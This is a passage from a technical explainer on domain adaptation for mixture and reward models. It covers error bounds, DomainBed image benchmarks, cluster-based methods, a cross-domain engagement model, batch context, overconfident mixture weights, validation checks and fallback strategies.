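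The worst possible loss here is 0.25. It occurs when the predictors make all their errors on grief prompts, which are five times as common in the new domain as in the sources. The bound approaches 0.25 as α grows without limit, because d then becomes the largest ratio of P(x) to Q(x). At α = 2, the bound would be 0.22 even if the domain hadn't changed, so several values of α are worth trying.

No rule for combining predictors can do much better in general. Mansour and colleagues prove that when all the sources are identical, some domain at the same distance has a classification error of 0.30. If the new domain contains inputs that no source could produce, such as prompts in a new language, Q(x) is zero for those inputs, so d is infinite and there is no guarantee.

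The bound also assumes that people in the new domain label inputs the same way as people in the sources. If each source's labelling rule differs from the new domain's by an average loss of at most δ on the new inputs, the bound rises by δ times the number of sources. With five sources and δ = 0.05, that adds 0.25. Measuring δ requires labels from the new domain, so unlabelled inputs alone can't bound the error caused by people labelling differently.

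A new domain may match no mixture of the sources even though it contains nothing new. In one of Mansour and colleagues' simulations, the data formed four clusters. Each of the two sources contained three of them, and the new domain contained all four equally often, which no mixture of the sources can match. Each source's predictor was wrong about a whole region, but the combined rule gave the weight to the better predictor in each region. If we ignore the overlap between clusters, d₂ is only 1.13. If a developer had learned the four clusters as components, instead of one predictor per source, the new domain would have been a mixture of them.

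### Tests on images

Researchers have long tested image recognition on new domains. A typical dataset is PACS, which contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of seven kinds of object. Researchers train a model on three of these styles and test it on the fourth.

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) introduced DomainBed, a common set of tests for methods meant to work in new domains. The paper compared eight specialised methods with ordinary training on the pooled data, using seven datasets and the same networks and tuning effort for every method. Across 45,900 trained networks, no specialised method beat ordinary training by more than a point on average. Ordinary training also beat the best published results on four datasets, which the paper attributes to a larger network, random changes to the training images, careful tuning and, on one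 dataset, more data. These results show how strong a well-tuned population model can be, but they don't test mixtures directly, because none of the eight methods averages the predictions of separate components.

Later work mostly agrees with the DomainBed result. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) still treats the success of pooled training as a puzzle, and quotes a 2025 claim that a better-tuned version, ERM++, beats all recent specialised methods on DomainBed. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) starts from the DomainBed result and makes a similar comparison on data that combine several media. However, *Connecting Domains and Contrasting Samples* (2025) reports that its method clearly beats all its baselines on PACS and on OfficeHome, a similar dataset of household objects.

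Published margins like these can disappear when someone repeats the experiment. CORAL, which makes the features of different domains have similar means and covariances, had the highest average of the specialised methods in DomainBed when Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tuned on held-out images from the training domains. In earlier results, it scored 1.5 points higher than ordinary training on TerraIncognita, a set of wildlife photographs from cameras in different places. *Common Principal Component Networks for Domain Generalization* (2026) reran CORAL on the same dataset and found that it scored 7.4 points lower than ordinary training.

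Two methods use clusters in place of recorded domains. Matsuura and Harada (2020), in *Domain Generalization Using a Mixture of Multiple Latent Domains*, group images by style, using the means and standard deviations of activations in the network's early layers. They then train the network so that a second network can't predict from its features which cluster an image came from. On PACS, accuracy with a small network was slightly higher using the clusters than using the true domain labels (74.4% against 74.1%). Without the training against the second network, almost all of the gain disappeared. The clusters therefore helped because they were used to train the network to ignore style differences, whereas a mixture uses clusters to weight its predictors.

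The other method, GUIDE, keeps the cluster information. Thomas and Ghadiyaram (2025), in *What's in a Latent?*, cluster features from diffusion models (image generators trained to remove noise) into "pseudo-domains". They then give the classifier each image's features together with the centre of its nearest cluster. On PACS, the clusters matched the true styles with a score of 0.85 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.59 for clusters of an ordinary classifier's features.

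The table shows accuracy in new domains. VLCS is a dataset whose domains are four older collections of photographs.

| Method and test | Ordinary training | Specialised method |
|---|---|---|
| CORAL, average of seven datasets | 67.0% | 67.2% |
| CORAL, TerraIncognita, earlier figures | 46.1% | 47.6% |
| CORAL, TerraIncognita, 2026 rerun | 49.0% | 41.6% |
| Style clusters, PACS | 78.7% | 81.8% |
| Style clusters, VLCS | 73.4% | 73.9% |
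| GUIDE, average of five datasets | 63.7% | 65.9% |
| GUIDE, PACS, both with ERM++ | 88.0% | 89.2% |
| GUIDE, TerraIncognita, both with ERM++ | 50.7% | 53.6% |

GUIDE's margins are optimistic because Thomas and Ghadiyaram chose the number of clusters using accuracy on the test domain. Without ERM++, GUIDE reached 87.1% on PACS, so better tuning alone improved ordinary training more than the pseudo-domains did. The remaining gain over ERM++ suggests the clusters help, particularly on TerraIncognita.

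The network and tuning affected scores on PACS more than the clustering methods did. Ordinary training scored from 65.3% to 88.0%, including the older baselines that Matsuura and Harada list, while neither clustering method gained more than 3.3 points. The tests may also be too easy for current models. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) finds that the domains in standard benchmarks are not well separated, and suggests that large models may have seen similar or identical images before the test.

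### Rewards in a new domain

A clean test of a reward model would keep the same people and change one thing at a time. They might judge replies on new topics, from a different chatbot, or in another language they speak. A drop in accuracy would then come from the change of domain, not a change of users. MiCRo's cross-dataset test, by contrast, changed the prompts, the replies and the rating criteria together.

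Another model went through a much larger change of domain. *World Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual User Engagement Simulation* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) trains an 8-billion-parameter language model on user histories from a Chinese short-video platform. Each of the 355,000 histories in the main training stage lists 150 videos and the user's reactions, such as likes, dislikes and comments. The model reads a history and predicts the user's reaction to another video. It has no explicit mixture components or mixture weights, so it infers the user's tastes from the history each time.

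The researchers then tested it, without further training, on English reviews of books, films and New York businesses. The task was to predict a user's rating from one to five stars. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time.

| | Amazon books | Amazon films | New York businesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best general language model | 26.3% | 29.3% | 24.1% |
| Best specialised method | 29.0% | 31.1% | 25.7% |
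| Engagement model | 32.9% | 34.5% | 29.2% |

The gains over the best specialised method are about three to four points, which suggests that some skill at reading a history carries over to other languages and products. Exact ratings are hard to predict, but the predictions were often close. On films, their correlation with the real ratings was 0.70.

The comparison leaves out the most important baseline, a population model, such as one that predicts each product's average rating. A model that only predicted which films people generally like could have a high correlation without using any information about the user. Another limitation is that the general language models tested, including o3 and DeepSeek-R1, date from 2025. Users, items, language and type of feedback all changed at once, so the results don't show which change reduces accuracy the most.

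Li, Xu and colleagues also used the predicted ratings as rewards to train a smaller model to recommend items. It chose the user's preferred item 38% to 43% of the time, about two to three percentage points more often than with the best alternative training method. They did not test it on live users. In a simulation of ten successive recommendations, the engagement model generated the users' reactions, so the high scores show only that the smaller model had learned to make recommendations that the engagement model scores highly.

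### When a batch of inputs helps

The first data a developer gets from a new domain is usually unlabelled inputs. *Towards Context-Aware Domain Generalization* (Müller, Kühmichel and colleagues, 2023) analyses when a batch of these inputs can improve predictions. Its model is a neural version of Blanchard and colleagues' method that takes a summary of the batch as an extra input.

Two conditions are provably necessary for a batch of inputs from a domain to improve the prediction for a single input. The batch must reveal something about the domain that the input alone doesn't, and knowing the domain must change the prediction for that input. If the batch identifies the domain exactly, the second condition is also sufficient. A batch therefore can't help an ideal model if domains differ only in how often each input appears and each input keeps the same label probabilities.

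A developer can check both conditions on the known sources before building anything complicated. The first check compares predicting the source from a single input with predicting it from an input plus its batch, and the second compares predicting the label with and without the name of the source. PACS failed the first check, because a single image is nearly always enough to tell a sketch from a photograph. On OfficeHome, the batch helped identify the domain, but even knowing the true domain didn't improve label predictions. As expected, batches brought no benefit on either dataset.

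Preferences are more promising, because people in different countries may want different replies, and a writer's country is often hard to tell from the prompt. But if knowing the country doesn't improve predictions for the known countries, estimating it from a batch won't help either.

The same batch summary can reveal that a domain is new. Müller and colleagues measure the summary's distance to the nearest summaries from training and flag the batch if that distance is unusually large. If the threshold is set so that 95% of held-out batches from known domains fall below it, the other 5% are falsely flagged.

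In one test, a model trained without winter data predicted bicycle rentals from the weather. The batch summaries distinguished winter from the known seasons perfectly, while features of single inputs did little better than chance. But the model's predictions were still much less accurate in winter. Its squared error rose from 2.1 in the known seasons to 5.7, almost as high as the 6.1 of a model without batches.

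### Confident weights that are wrong

Mixture weights always sum to one, so they show which component fits best but not whether any fits well. Suppose two language-model experts each have a log loss of about 3 per token on their own domains. On a text from a new domain, their losses are 6.00 and 6.14 per token. After fifty tokens, the difference adds up to 7, so the better expert has about 1,100 times the weight of the other, or more than 0.999 of the total, although it predicts the text very badly. Normalising the weights discards the increase of about 3 in both losses, which is much more important than the 0.14 difference between them.

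Labels can mislead in the same way. Suppose a newcomer chooses between two replies ten times. Type A gives each of the newcomer's choices a probability of 0.2, and type B gives each 0.1. If the weights start at 70% on A and 30% on B, Bayes' rule moves more than 99.9% of the weight to A, even though A favored the other reply in all ten comparisons.

A simple safeguard is an extra component that gives every choice a probability of 0.5. If it starts with 1% of the weight, taken from type A, its weight rises to 99.3% after these ten choices. For a user who makes type A's usual choice in eight of the ten comparisons, its weight falls to about 0.2%. The safeguard therefore has almost no effect on predictions for ordinary users, and a high weight on it is a warning that the person fits none of the known types.

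### Checks to run

The developer can rehearse the move to a new domain by leaving out each known source in turn, refitting the components without it, and setting the weights as they would be set in deployment. The result can then be compared with a population model trained on the same remaining sources. The developer can also find the best fixed weights using some of the left-out source's labels and score them on the rest. If even those weights predict badly, the source probably contains a new type or different behaviour. If they predict well but the weights set as in deployment don't, the method of setting the weights is at fault.

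With few sources, the average result can be misleading. If the mixture beats the population model by 4, 3, 2 and 1 points on four sources and loses by 5 on a fifth, the average gain is 1.0 with a standard error of 1.6, but the 5-point loss deserves more attention.

Leaving sources out is less reliable for choosing settings such as the learning rate. In DomainBed, ordinary training averaged 63.8% accuracy when Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tuned it this way and 67.0% when they tuned it on held-out examples from the training domains. Most of the difference came from one dataset with only two training domains, where leaving one out meant training on the other alone.

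Before normalising the weights, the developer should check the likelihood of inputs from the new domain under the known sources. In the distribution-weighted rule, this is the denominator, the sum of z_j Q_j(x) over the sources. Longer texts tend to be less probable, so the comparison should use the average log likelihood per token. If far more than 5% of the new texts fall below the 5th percentile for held-out texts from known sources, the domain probably contains something new. Even if the likelihoods are normal, people in the new domain may want different things.

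If the mixture weights are close to equal for nearly every input, the inputs don't distinguish the components, and the mixture is only a fixed average. If the weights are much more concentrated than on the known sources, the text may be long or typical of one type, or it may be far from every type, as in the example with two experts. The likelihood helps distinguish these cases.

Estimates of the new shares can also contradict each other. In the parish example, the count of mentions gave type B users a share of 31% instead of 70% because the way they write had changed. A classifier based on other features of the prompts might still give 70%. If only the shares had changed, the two estimates would differ only by sampling error. An impossible estimate, such as a negative share, is an even clearer sign that something else has changed.

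Only labels can show that people want different replies to the same prompts. The developer needs fewer labels if they first compute the choices of the mixture and the population model, then ask people to judge only the comparisons on which the two disagree. Suppose the models disagree on 40 of 200 comparisons, and the mixture is right on 26 of these. Its advantage over all 200 is (26 − 14)/200, or six percentage points, with a standard error of about three. Labels for the other 160 wouldn't change the estimated advantage, because on each of those the models are either both right or both wrong. The labels should come from many people and cover many topics, so that one unusual rater or prompt doesn't decide the result.

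### When to fall back

Falling back can help a lot when the developer has a model known to be robust. Müller and colleagues showed this with coloured images of handwritten digits, where the label depended mostly on whether the digit was below five. The digit's shape predicted the label 75% of the time. The background colour matched the label 90% of the time in one training domain and 80% in the other, but only 10% in the new domain.

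| Model | Known domains | New domain |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 84.6% | 10.2% |
| Model designed to ignore colour | 72.8% | 73.1% |
| Switching between them, based on single images | 84.0% | 14.0% |
| Switching between them, based on batches | 84.1% | 73.1% |

A batch of images can reveal the change, but a single image can't, because every combination of shape and colour also occurs in training. If colour and shape are independent given the label, they agree in 70% and 65% of images in the training domains but in only 30% in the new one. The researchers knew in advance that shape was the reliable feature, but a developer working with preferences rarely knows which features will stay reliable.

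The simplest fallback for a mixture is to reset the weights to the training shares, which gives roughly the population model's predictions. This is sensible when the likelihoods are unusually low, when estimates of the new shares are inconsistent with each other, or when the new weights do no better than the training shares on the labelled sample. A developer with no labels from the new domain should be especially cautious about changing the weights by a large amount.

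The population model may fail too. For the newcomer with ten surprising choices, the old weights of 70% and 30% also give the wrong reply the higher score every time. For one such person, the system can ask a question, or fit a personal vector once there are enough labels. If many people in the new domain fit none of the types, the developer needs to collect labels there and either train a new component or refit the old ones. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz make a similar point about image tests, where the easiest way to classify cartoons in practice would be to label a small set of them.
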